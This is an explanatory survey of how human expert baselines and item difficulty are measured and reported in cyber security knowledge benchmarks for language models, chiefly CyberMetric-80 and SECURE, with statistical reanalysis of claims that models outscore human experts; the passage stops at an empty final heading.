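# Human expert baselines and question difficulty in cyber security knowledge benchmarks

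## Human baselines and item difficulty: the basic ideas

A cyber security knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to score what a language model knows about protecting computers and networks. Most are multiple choice, and each question, or item, usually has four options, one of them right. The score is the share of items the model gets right. Benchmarks vary widely in size. The security tests in *MiST* (2026), a paper on training language models for security work, include one of 100 items, one of 3,000, and one of 466 true/false questions about known software vulnerabilities.

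The 100-item test is the computer security part of MMLU, a 57-subject exam that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). One item reads, "Three of the following are classic security properties; which one is not?" The options are confidentiality, availability, correctness and integrity. The right answer is correctness, because introductory courses teach the other three as a trio.

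The checklist in *RedSage* (2026), which describes a language model for security, calls for multiple-choice questions that make sense without outside context, have one correct option and plausible wrong ones, and rely on facts that will not go out of date. The last criterion allows questions about how an attack works but rules out questions about which version of a tool is current.

A model's score of 90% on a test like this means little without knowing how people score. It is remarkable if working analysts average 50% on the same items, but worse than the analysts if they average 98%. Some benchmark builders therefore add a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items. Several report that models score higher than people. *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024), for example, reports that the best model it tested outscored all of its human experts.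 The value of such a comparison depends on how the baseline was produced, how hard the questions are, and who finds them hard.

### The choices behind a human score

The choice of people can change a human baseline more than any other factor. On MMLU, random guessing scores 25%. Workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 43.9%, about 9 points above the Mechanical Turk workers and 46 points below the expert estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues produced that estimate without having anyone take the test. They used the 95th-percentile score on the real exams behind the questions (around 87% for the US medical licensing exams) and made educated guesses where those scores were missing.

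The word "expert" covers a wide range. For MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images, the human experts were ninety college seniors, three to a subject, who could consult textbooks, according to the summary in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026). Their reported accuracy ranged from 76.2% to 88.6%. Security is also a broad field. A cryptographer, a compliance auditor and a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission) have rather little day-to-day knowledge in common, so most questions on a test that spans all their fields fall outside each person's specialty. A model that beats their average score may still know less cryptography than the cryptographer.

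The choice of items also matters, especially when builders select them using people's answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the Diamond subset of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, includes only items that both expert validators got right and most of the skilled non-experts got wrong. Experts scored 65% on the full set. An expert score on Diamond computed from those same validators' answers would be 100% because of how the items were selected. Other experts would presumably score lower.

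Human baselines also depend on the time and aids people are given. GPQA's non-experts had unrestricted web access, used it for more than half an hour on average, and still scored only 34%. Security studies often test people closed-book, without search, documents or AI help. This allows a clean comparison of recall, but a model trained on much of the web has its largest advantage in recall, and analysts look things up at work.

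*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far test conditions alone can shift a human baseline by having participants answer the same questions about pictures under four conditions. They averaged 66.9% when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before seeing the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked. Of twenty models, thirteen scored higher than people under the first of these conditions and six under the second. Viewing time has no direct counterpart in a written security quiz, but a time limit or a ban on consulting documentation could plausibly have a similar effect.

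Participants' effort is harder to judge from a report. People who take a licensing exam have studied for it and have a career at stake, whereas volunteers answering a long questionnaire have neither reason to try hard. Kang and colleagues put eight attention checks into their main study, and in a follow-up with 34 online participants they excluded one person for simply clicking through. A baseline without such checks probably includes some answers from people who clicked through, which lower the baseline score.

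A human baseline also depends on how the group's scores are summarized. The mean describes a typical member. The best person's score is partly luck. If twenty people each have an 80% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly, their expected mean is 80%, but the top scorer will typically get near 87% without knowing more than the others. A panel vote can also score above the mean, because members who are right can outvote one who is wrong. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be right on about 78% of items. The same group can therefore have typical, best and panel scores many points apart, and a model may score above one of them and below another.

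Published reports often leave these choices out. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduce picture-question benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human score and another 28 gave one without stating the number of participants.

### Standard errors and the correction for guessing

Suppose a model gets a share p of n items right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the builders might have used. The standard error of the score, which measures how far it would typically move with a fresh draw, is then

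standard error over items = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 90% on 80 items, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the score at that level, extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 83% to 97%. With 2,000 items, the same score has a margin of only 1.3 points either way.

The formula fails near the top of the scale, where current models tend to score. For 80 right out of 80, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller tests. The paper recommends Wilson's interval, a 1927 formula that works properly near 100%, or a Bayesian alternative. For 80 out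 of 80, Wilson's interval runs from 95.4% to 100%.

A human average has another source of error, namely the people. If N people took the test and their scores have standard deviation s, then

standard error over people = s/√N

If ten people's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of their mean is 3.8 points. With so few people, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval should be about 2.26 instead of 1.96, which makes the margin 8.6 points either way. This margin covers the variation expected if another group from the same pool answered the same questions. It does not cover variation from changing the questions.

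For two independent scores, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If two models have answered the same items, Miller advises researchers to take the difference on each item instead, which gives a more precise estimate because questions hard for both cancel out. The same method works for comparing a model with a group of people, provided the benchmark's builders publish how people did on each item.

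These calculations do not correct for bias. Many baselines use a convenience sample, meaning people who volunteered or were easy to reach, rather than a random sample of the profession. A narrow interval around their average score is therefore not evidence of how other professionals would score.

The remaining adjustment concerns guessing. The chance level is the score one expects from random answers, 25% with four options and 50% with true/false. Suppose a test taker knows a share k of the answers and picks blindly on the rest. The expected score is k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives

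corrected score = (score − chance)/(1 − chance)

After correction for guessing, a raw score of 70% becomes 60% on a four-option test and 40% on a true/false test. The same correction lowers the crowd workers' MMLU score from 34.5% to about 13%.

*HumanVQA* provides a test of the correction for chance, because people answered 192 of its items in two formats, once with two options and once with the original set (chance level about 25%). Under the most favorable viewing condition, they averaged 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original set, a drop of almost 16 points. After correction, the averages are 47% and 44%. The corrected scores also agree to within about three points in the other three conditions, so chance accounts for nearly all of the apparent drop.

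The correction assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, but test takers are often in between. Someone who can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and the formula then credits them with knowing an answer they only partly know. The correction also assumes that everyone guesses when they don't know the answer. *SECURE* (2024), a security benchmark, allows a model to answer X when it does not know. If a model answers X, the formula deducts points for guesses it never made.

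### Item difficulty and discrimination

So far, every item has counted equally. To examine items individually, researchers need a response matrix, a table showing which items each test taker answered correctly. Two statistics can be calculated directly from it.

Item difficulty, in the simplest sense, is the share of test takers who get the item right. A high number means an easy item. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) use the clearer name "item facility" in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* Discrimination is how well an item separates strong test takers from weak ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines it as the correlation, across test takers, between the result on the item and the score on all the other items. A good item has a clearly positive value. One MMLU item in that paper has a value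 of 0.84.

Here is an invented example with five people and four items, where 1 stands for a correct answer according to the key:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Boris | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Emil | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share correct | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.91 | |

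Items 3 and 4 are equally difficult, so a report that gave only the share correct would not distinguish them. But the only two people marked correct on item 4 are the two who do worst on the rest of the test, so someone should recheck that question.

Suppose item 4 is about classic security properties. Ana, Boris and Chen chose correctness, and Dana and Emil chose availability. The right answer is correctness, but the key lists availability. This is a real error that Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found in MMLU and reported in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. With the key corrected, item 4 has a discrimination of +0.91 and the group's average rises from 55% to 60%. Chen and Dana had two points each, but now Chen has three and Dana has one. The discriminations of the other items also rise, to 0.59, 0.91 and 0.65, because the faulty item had distorted the scores used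 to calculate them.

The correlation leaves out the item itself because, on a short test, including it in the total would substantially inflate the result. Under the wrong key, item 2's discrimination would rise from 0.17 to 0.76.

Five people are far too few in practice, because even if the answers to item 4 had nothing to do with ability, its two correct marks would fall on the two weakest people one time in ten. A negative value is a reason to examine an item, which may have some other fault or none. The question may be ambiguous, or it may depend on a skill outside the subject, such as coping with an odd format. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) calls this second problem construct misalignment. Truong and colleagues used a related statistic to pick out fifty suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks, and reviewers confirmed flaws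 in up to 84% of them, depending on the benchmark.

### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

A low share correct can mean a hard item or a weak group, and the share alone does not tell one which. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that separate the two by placing people's ability and items' difficulty on one scale. The simplest, as Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) set out in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, is the Rasch model:

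P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the item's difficulty, with higher difficulty numbers for harder items. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

Truong and colleagues prove that if a person's total score contains everything the answers reveal about ability, and answers to different items are otherwise independent, then the Rasch model must hold. Anyone who ranks AI models by percentage correct, and assumes the individual answers reveal nothing more about ability, is therefore already assuming the Rasch model. Under the Rasch model, the chance of success on every item rises with ability, so people who do well on the rest of the test should also do better on each item. Negative discrimination,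 where they do worse on an item, is therefore a warning sign.

Under the Rasch model all items separate people equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops that restriction and gives each item its own discrimination a:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

For a person one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 88% if a is 2 and 62% if a is 0.5. Both a and the correlation from the previous example measure much the same property, but in different ways. In both models, the chance of a correct answer falls toward zero for a weak enough person, which is wrong for multiple choice because people sometimes guess correctly. Säuberli and colleagues use a three-parameter version that adds a minimum chance of success to account for guessing, typically near 25% for four options.

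These models need a lot of data. Truong and colleagues note that ordinary exams draw on thousands to tens of thousands of test takers, and they recommend using answers from 60 to 80 language models to check benchmark items. A few dozen human participants are enough to estimate the mean score and, roughly, the share who answer each item correctly, but too few to fit a two-parameter model reliably.

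### Difficulty for whom

On an item with Rasch difficulty 0, 27% of students with ability −1 answer correctly, compared with 73% of practitioners with ability +1. The percentage correct therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which group answered the item.

IRT offers a possible way around this. Säuberli and colleagues list as one of its advantages that an item's parameters do not depend on who took the test. That holds as long as one scale fits everyone. In the Rasch model, this means that the items hardest for one group are also the hardest for the other. This may be roughly true of students and practitioners of the same subject, but there is less reason to expect it of people and language models. For example, the number of the document that defines an internet protocol is very hard for a person to recall, but probably easy for a model trained on the documents.

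Säuberli and colleagues tested whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for language models. They used 18 open models and more than a thousand items from American school assessments and English-language exams, and correlated the share of human test takers who answered each item correctly with the probability each model gave to the right answer. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 in the subset with the closest match and were mostly weaker elsewhere. On some fourth-grade history items, models were more confident when the item was harder for children. The models were small by today's standards and the items did not cover security, but the results suggest that difficulty for models is an unreliable guide to difficulty for people, and vice versa.

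Even among models, difficulty depends on which ones are tested. MMLU-Pro's designers meant it to be harder than its predecessor, MMLU, but the paper on item-level data releases found that a substantial share of its items were very easy for 72 models from after June 2024. Some security tests are even easier for models. *CyberCertBench* (2026) reports that leading models score at or near 100% on MMLU's computer security questions and on the 80-item version of CyberMetric. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a test "saturated" when it no longer tells models apart in this way. An item that every model gets right has no discrimination among them, since there is no variation to correlate, but it may still separate a first-year student from an analyst.

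## CyberMetric-80: thirty volunteers and eighty questions

Human volunteers took the 80-question version of CyberMetric, on which leading models now score at or near 100%. Tihanyi and colleagues published the benchmark in February 2024 and a revised version that June. The full set has 10,000 questions, far too many for a volunteer to answer, so a panel of specialists chose 80 that span the field. Each panelist had at least ten years' experience and certificates such as CISSP, a broad qualification in security management, or OSCP, which candidates earn by breaking into practice systems.

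Tihanyi and colleagues recruited 30 people through their own social networks and by approaching universities, research institutions and the Big Four accounting and consulting firms. This was a convenience sample, though they deliberately sought people at all levels from beginner to expert. The volunteers filled in a Google Forms questionnaire that also asked about age, gender, education and years of experience. The researchers told them to work closed-book but did not supervise them. An expert typically needed 40 to 60 minutes, or 30 to 45 seconds per question.

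Nineteen of the volunteers had worked in security and nine had not. The researchers excluded the other two for using GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

The researchers argue that the test's length deterred careless answering, since only a committed person would finish 80 questions. This is plausible for volunteers doing a colleague a favor, but the scores can't confirm it. Blind guessing on 80 four-option questions gives 20 right answers on average. One beginner got 17 and another 25, scores that could come from honest guesses on an unfamiliar subject or from careless clicking.

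### The two participants who used GPT-3.5

The two excluded people reported no security experience, yet they scored 87.5% and 83.75%, higher than most of the experienced group. Their wrong answers matched GPT-3.5's in 92% of cases, and both then confirmed that they had used the model.

Matching mistakes are much stronger evidence that someone used GPT-3.5 than a high score is. GPT-3.5 averaged 70 correct answers out of 80, so it missed about ten questions. Someone working alone would miss some of those ten but also plenty of others, and even on a question both missed, they could pick any of three wrong options. It is very unlikely that nearly all of a person's errors would match GPT-3.5's by chance.

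The method worked because GPT-3.5 made enough mistakes to form a recognizable pattern, and because a high score from a beginner was suspicious. Two experienced participants also scored 87.5%, which was unremarkable given their experience. The paper reports the comparison of errors only for the excluded pair. Copying from GPT-4 would have been harder to detect this way, since it missed only about four items. Anyone who copied all its answers would have scored about 76, five more than the highest participant score, so probably no one did. But the total scores would not reveal whether a participant had asked a chatbot or a search engine about a dozen hard questions.

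How often people do this is better documented for paid online studies than for volunteers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 submissions on Prolific, a site where researchers pay people to take part in studies. About 68% of these users had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but only 1% of submissions were assisted. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning. About half involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector would miss because it screens only open-ended questions. Assistance was also more common in longer studies, which is a little worrying for an hour-long quiz.

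AI use appears to be far more common in other samples. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short privacy survey and suspected 8% of Prolific participants and 84% of Mechanical Turk participants of using AI. When they asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from four to none, a difference that could be chance. Every Prolific participant denied using AI, including those the researchers had flagged. The researchers flagged responses mostly for copying and pasting, so their method would be of little use for a multiple-choice quiz, where an answer takes one click.

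The two confirmed cases among CyberMetric's 30 volunteers are therefore a minimum. Undetected help would usually raise the human average. If the excluded pair had stayed in the beginners' group, that group's average would have risen from 46.5% to 53.6%. If they had instead claimed experience, the experienced group's average would have risen by only one point.

Unsupervised testing raised scores modestly even before chatbots. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* summarizes a meta-analysis of 49 studies from 2001 to 2017, in which unsupervised test takers scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than supervised ones. Given the spread of scores among CyberMetric's experienced participants, that would be about two percentage points. The effect could be larger now that a chatbot can answer most of the questions.

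AI users don't always score well, though. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answer correctly. Of the other participants, 91% got it right, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, perhaps because they pasted AI text into the open-ended boxes and clicked through the rest. Still, most of these threats inflate human scores, so they would tend to shrink the models' lead over people.

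### Recalculating the human scores

Both versions of the paper give 72.24% as the experienced group's mean, but the individual scores printed above it average 75.3%. Converted into correct answers out of 80, those scores total 1,145, or an average of 60.3 per person.

The error seems to be in the addition. Two participants scored 58.75%, and leaving one of these scores out of the sum while still dividing by 19 gives exactly 72.24%. The first version also gives a "mean accuracy" of 53.83 for all 30 participants, which is the mean number of correct answers and corresponds to about 67%.

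The individual scores also allow a breakdown by experience:

| Experience in security | People | Range of right answers (out of 80) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 5 | 66–71 | 85.8% |
| 5 to 10 years | 4 | 57–66 | 76.3% |
| 1 to 5 years | 10 | 43–70 | 69.8% |
| All experienced | 19 | 43–71 | 75.3% |
| None | 9 | 17–51 | 46.5% |

The scores of the 19 experienced volunteers have a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points, which gives their mean a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% confidence interval of 70.2% to 80.5%, using a multiplier of 2.10. The interval applies to similar volunteers, not to the whole profession, which might have a quite different mix of jobs and seniority.

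Tihanyi and colleagues describe all 19 experienced participants as highly skilled, but more than half of them had between one and five years in the field. If "expert" means someone with a decade of practice, the better baseline is the five veterans' score of 85.8%, which is more than 13 points above the reported mean. The 95% interval for that score runs from about 82.5% to 89%.

Scores rose with experience, which is some evidence that the questions measure something people learn at work. It isn't conclusive, because four of the five veterans also have doctorates, and two people with under five years' experience scored as high as the veterans. Beginners also did much better than chance, which the researchers attribute to the participants' English, because the wording of some questions gives away the answer.

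One question from Tihanyi and colleagues, which a UK government library of model evaluations uses as its example, asks for the purpose of a key-derivation function in cryptography. Three options are short phrases such as "Generate public keys." The fourth is a full sentence explaining that these functions are algorithms that transform a secret into keys and other parameters. A reader who has never heard of key derivation could still answer correctly by picking the option that sounds like a definition.

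### Did the models significantly outperform everyone?

In the revised version, Tihanyi and colleagues write that three models "significantly outperform any human beings." The models are OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, and Mistral's open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. GPT-4o got 77 of the 80 questions right and Mixtral got 74. The highest-scoring person, who has a PhD and three security certificates, got 71.

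All three models scored higher than every participant, but that alone doesn't show that the gaps are statistically significant. A gap is usually considered significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Here, the chance comes from which questions were chosen.

The simplest check treats the two scores as unrelated samples. GPT-4o made three mistakes and the best person made nine. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the twelve mistakes had fallen at random among the 160 answers. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.13. For Mixtral, which made six mistakes, it is about 0.59, so neither model's gap from the best person is statistically significant.

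McNemar's test, by contrast, uses the fact that both answered the same questions. It counts only the questions that one got right and the other missed. If the two were equally good, these would split roughly evenly between them, like tosses of a fair coin.

To run the test, one has to know which items each of them missed. The paper gives only the person's total, but four cases cover everything that could have happened with GPT-4o:

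| Items both missed | Missed only by the person | Missed only by GPT-4o | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

The gap is six items in every row, but it is significant only if the person also missed all three items that GPT-4o missed. That could be true, since some questions were hard for both people and models, but no one can tell from the totals. Mixtral's lead cannot be significant, because the p-value would be 0.25 even if the person missed all six items that Mixtral missed.

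The models' scores also depend partly on chance. The researchers ran each model four times at a setting that makes its answers vary, while the people took the test once. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 scored between 75 and 78, a spread of almost four percentage points, and Mixtral between 73 and 75. GPT-3.5 beat the best person in only one run, with 72, and scored 70, 68 and 70 in the others.

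The phrase "any human beings" is broader still, because it includes people who did not take part. None of the five veterans who did take part beat GPT-4o, but if they were a random sample of everyone with that much experience, that result would be compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 45% of such people being able to beat it. The true share is probably much lower, because the five scores are close together and well below 77, but five people are too few to show that it is zero.

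The comparison with averages is much better supported. Mixtral's 92.5% is far above the experienced group's interval and also above the veterans' interval. On these 80 questions, the leading models of 2024 beat the average veteran. The gap could be narrower or wider on a new set of 80 questions.

### Models as authors and screeners of the questions

Language models also helped to make the test. GPT-3.5 generated 11,000 questions from 580 standards, guidelines and other publications, writing ten for each chunk of about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words). Human reviewers and another model, Falcon-180B, then removed irrelevant questions and corrected the language.

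To find wrong answer keys, the researchers gave GPT-4 the remaining 10,470 questions and asked it to flag those where it was very confident that the key was wrong, according to the first version of the paper. Human experts reviewed the roughly 1,620 flagged questions and found many real faults. Some questions had several right answers, and others were out of date, such as one about the most widely used web server. The revised version lists three screening models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mixtral. GPT-4o and Mixtral are also among the three models that reportedly outscored every volunteer, and the other, GPT-4-turbo, is closely related to GPT-4.

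Correcting a wrong answer key helps any person or model that answers correctly, but the screening can miss errors that GPT-4o shares. If GPT-4o answers correctly, its answer differs from the wrong key and a person reviews the question. If it gives the same wrong answer as the key, the question stays in the test, GPT-4o gets a point, and an expert who answers correctly loses one. Deletions can also help the screening models, since reviewers may drop a sound but awkward question because a model flagged it, when that model would have gotten it wrong.

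A few such items would be enough to change the result. If a participant answered one correctly and GPT-4o matched the wrong key, correcting the key would give the participant a point and take one from GPT-4o, shifting the gap by two. Three such corrections would erase GPT-4o's six-point lead over the best participant, and two would put that participant ahead of Mixtral.

The use of GPT-3.5 to write the questions is less of a concern. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests and then take them. On language-understanding tests, the models did better on their own questions than on human-written ones, by about 6% of the average model's score. Wrong answer keys accounted for about 80% of that advantage, because a model tends to make the same mistake when writing the key and when answering. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025)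 found a stronger effect, mainly in machine translation, where each model ranked itself first when it both wrote the test and graded the answers.

But GPT-3.5 is not one of the three winners, and its average of 70 is one question below the best person's score. It also had the source document when it wrote each question, so its answer keys depended less on its memory than those in *Silencer* did. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo come from the same company as GPT-3.5 and could share some of its tendencies, though no one has measured whether this raises their CyberMetric scores.

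It is unknown how much this affects the 80 questions. The paper doesn't report how many of them the models flagged, or how often reviewers changed a key to match a model's answer. The panel that chose the 80 reviewed them again and may well have caught the worst errors. Specialists could test this directly by answering the 80 questions from the sources, without seeing the keys or any model's answers.

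### The hardest questions

Tihanyi and colleagues list five questions that at most a quarter of participants answered correctly:

- What the security of DLIES, an encryption scheme, essentially requires.
- Which document gives the recommendation for elliptic curve cryptography.
- What the purpose of implementing monitoring systems is.
- What the primary goal of an information security governance strategy is.
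- What NIST, the US standards agency, recommends for creating a strong password.

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so people did no better than chance on these items, and on some they must have preferred a wrong option. The first two questions test obscure facts. The DLIES item is based on a 2023 German government guideline that sets minimum sizes for two prime numbers, and even the paper's explanation gives both 250 and 256 bits for the smaller one.

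The questions about monitoring and governance are hard for a different reason. Any security manager could name several purposes for a monitoring system, but the right answer depends on which one the source document put first, or on how GPT-3.5 summarized the document. If experienced people mostly chose another option, the right answer may depend more on the source's wording than on security knowledge. The paper doesn't split these results by experience, so readers can't check whether the strongest participants were the ones who answered correctly.

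The DLIES and password questions were hard for models too. The other three appear only on the human list. Models might do better on them because they have memorized more documents, or because they interpret vague questions the same way as GPT-3.5, which generated them. A shared error that the screening missed would produce the same pattern.

Models had trouble with recent guidance that contradicts older advice. For decades many organizations made people change their passwords regularly, and most training text on the subject recommends it. NIST now advises against forced changes unless there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. Models also had trouble with arithmetic. Most could not convert the subnet mask 255.255.248.0 into its short form, /21, without outside help. When asked for the exclusive-or of two binary numbers, Mixtral wrote out the correct result, labeled it as the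 result of a different operation, and gave another number as its answer.

### Newer models on the same 80 questions

These weaknesses have largely disappeared. *CyberCertBench* tested 45 models on CyberMetric-80 as well as on certification questions. On CyberMetric-80, Llama 3.1 405B scored 100%, GPT-5 Mini 98.8% and GPT-5 97.5%, and 38 of the 45 models scored higher than the best human participant in 2024. The weakest model, a version of Llama small enough to run on a phone, scored 83.8%, more than eight points above the average of the 19 experienced people.

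Better models account for only part of the improvement since 2024. Llama 2-70B scored between 72.5% and 75% in the original study and 86.2% in *CyberCertBench*. GPT-3.5 rose from an average of 87.5% to 95%, a gain as large as GPT-4o's lead over the best person. The later tests gave each model five solved examples before every question and turned off random variation in its answers, and the exact model versions may also have differed. The human participants got no solved examples, so the newer scores aren't directly comparable with theirs.

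The questions and answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. No one has reported how much that adds to the models' scores.

At this level the test can't rank the leading models. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 405B are two questions apart, well within the variation that GPT-4 showed between runs in 2024. *CyberCertBench* tried to sort the 80 questions into easy, medium and hard using the models' results. GPT-5 was then asked to describe each group, and its description of the hard one includes binary arithmetic, exact options for command-line tools, and DLIES again. But when GPT-5 used such descriptions to sort questions it had not seen, it did worse than random guessing. The paper attributes this to the set having too few hard questions left.

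## Industrial control and automotive security: panels of fourteen and seventeen

CyberMetric's questions span the whole field of security, while two other studies tested people on narrower parts of it. *SECURE* tested 14 people on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power grids and water plants. *Assessing LLMs models' knowledge of automotive cyberthreats benchmarking autoISAC framework* (Scarano, Mannella and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 people on cyberattacks against cars. In both studies, the models' average score was higher than the people's.

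### SECURE's fourteen participants

SECURE has six sets of tasks, and the human study used three. MAET tests recall of ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, and CWET tests recall of CWE, a similar catalog of weaknesses in software and hardware. Both use four-option questions. KCV consists of true/false statements about vulnerabilities published in 2024. Each statement comes with the vulnerability's official record, so KCV tests careful reading more than memory.

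The four-option questions vary in what they require. One asks which technique a defender addresses by restricting registry permissions. The options are phishing, denial of service, unauthorized registry modifications and SQL injection, so a test-taker can find the answer by matching the word "registry". Another asks for the main vulnerability behind CAPEC-477, an entry in a catalog of attack patterns. Someone who knows that attack well may still miss the question because they don't know its number.

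Seven participants were PhD students and seven were professionals in cybersecurity and threat intelligence, with two to ten years' experience. Each received 75 questions in three sets and marked their confidence as high or low. These are the averages, with the correction for guessing added:

| Set | Options | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing | Confidence | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAET | 4 | 77% | 69% | 76% | 25 |
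| CWET | 4 | 78% | 71% | 81% | 23 |
| KCV | 2 | 68% | 36% | 72% | 30 |

KCV looks about ten points harder than the other two sets, but the correction widens the gap to more than thirty. Most participants found it difficult because they had to analyze a vulnerability record before judging each statement. One KCV statement attributes a flaw in a database tool to the handling of JSON values, while the record attributes it to JSON keys. All seven models tested missed the difference.

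The paper doesn't state whether participants worked closed-book or under supervision. If each set had 25 questions, they spent about a minute on each (compared with 30 to 45 seconds on CyberMetric), which is long enough to look up a catalog entry.

Average confidence is close to average accuracy in every set, but these averages can't show whether participants were more accurate when they were confident. The confidence figure is probably the share of answers marked "high." If participants were confident in 76% of their MAET answers and got 77% right, anywhere from 70% to 100% of the confident answers could have been right. At 70%, all the unsure answers would have been right. The researchers compared confidence with accuracy for two models on CWET and found that less confident answers were less accurate, but they did not publish the same comparison for people.

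### Seventy-five questions for people, 2,502 for models

The models answered the full sets, while people answered only 75 questions. A copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, contains 1,072 questions for MAET, 964 for CWET and 466 for KCV. The paper doesn't report any model's score on the 75 questions or explain how the researchers chose them.

If the 25 questions were chosen at random, the comparison is fair but imprecise. Suppose the 14 participants' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the share of participants who answer correctly has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions. Then the human average has a standard error of 3.2 points from the choice of people and 4 points from the choice of questions. The combined standard error is about 5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 10 points.

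ChatGPT-4 scored 11.6 points above the human average on both MAET and CWET and 19.6 above it on KCV, so its lead would probably hold on a common set of questions. Mixtral-8x7B led by only 3.9 points on MAET and 5.4 on CWET, both well within the margin. If the researchers picked unusually clear or hard questions for the participants, the comparison is also biased, in an unknown direction.

The paper concludes that language models outperform people on all three tasks. Most of the models did, but Mistral-7B scored 64.2% on KCV, almost four points below the human average. Lily-Cybersecurity-7B, a small model, scored below the human average on all three sets in both *RedSage* and *MiST*, despite being tuned for security.

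Scores on these sets have risen surprisingly little since 2024, despite stronger models. In *RedSage*, GPT-5 scored 92.4% on MAET, 92.7% on CWET and 88.7% on KCV. The largest *MiST* model reached 95.4%, 94.1% and 89.4%. Both KCV scores are only one or two points above ChatGPT-4's 87.6%. Wrong answer keys or the test conditions could explain a plateau just below 90%. Both teams switched off extended reasoning where a model offered it, and reasoning should help on a test of careful reading. When SECURE's researchers asked ChatGPT-4 to explain its answers step by step, its KCV accuracy rose by about 2.5%.

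### Students and professionals

The PhD students averaged 77.3% across the three sets and the professionals 72.2%, a gap of about four questions in 75. With seven people in each group, the comparison can detect a very large difference but not one of this size.

The paper gives no standard deviations. With seven people in each group, a gap of 5.1 points would be significant in a t-test, the usual way to compare two small groups' averages, only if scores within the groups had a standard deviation below about 4.4 points. Luck alone would probably produce more variation than that. If everyone had the same 75% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores would have a standard deviation of 5 points.

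People also differ in what they know. If SECURE's participants' scores varied as much as those of CyberMetric's experienced volunteers, which had a standard deviation of 10.7 points, the 95% interval for the gap between the two groups would run from a 7-point lead for the professionals to an 18-point lead for the students. A study would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5.1 points.

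The result doesn't show that students know more than practitioners, but it is evidence against practitioners having a large advantage on these questions. The lack of a large advantage is a problem for anyone who defines an "expert" as a person with a job in the field. It may be because the questions come from reference catalogs, which students may read more often than analysts do. Some students may also have seen the questions before. Master's and PhD students checked SECURE's questions for errors, and the paper doesn't say whether any of them later took the test.

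The researchers call the participants "human subjects" rather than experts. When they divided SECURE's questions into two levels, they defined an expert as someone with at least five years' experience in security and a novice as someone with one or two. Some participants would not qualify as experts under that definition.

### Difficulty requested in a prompt

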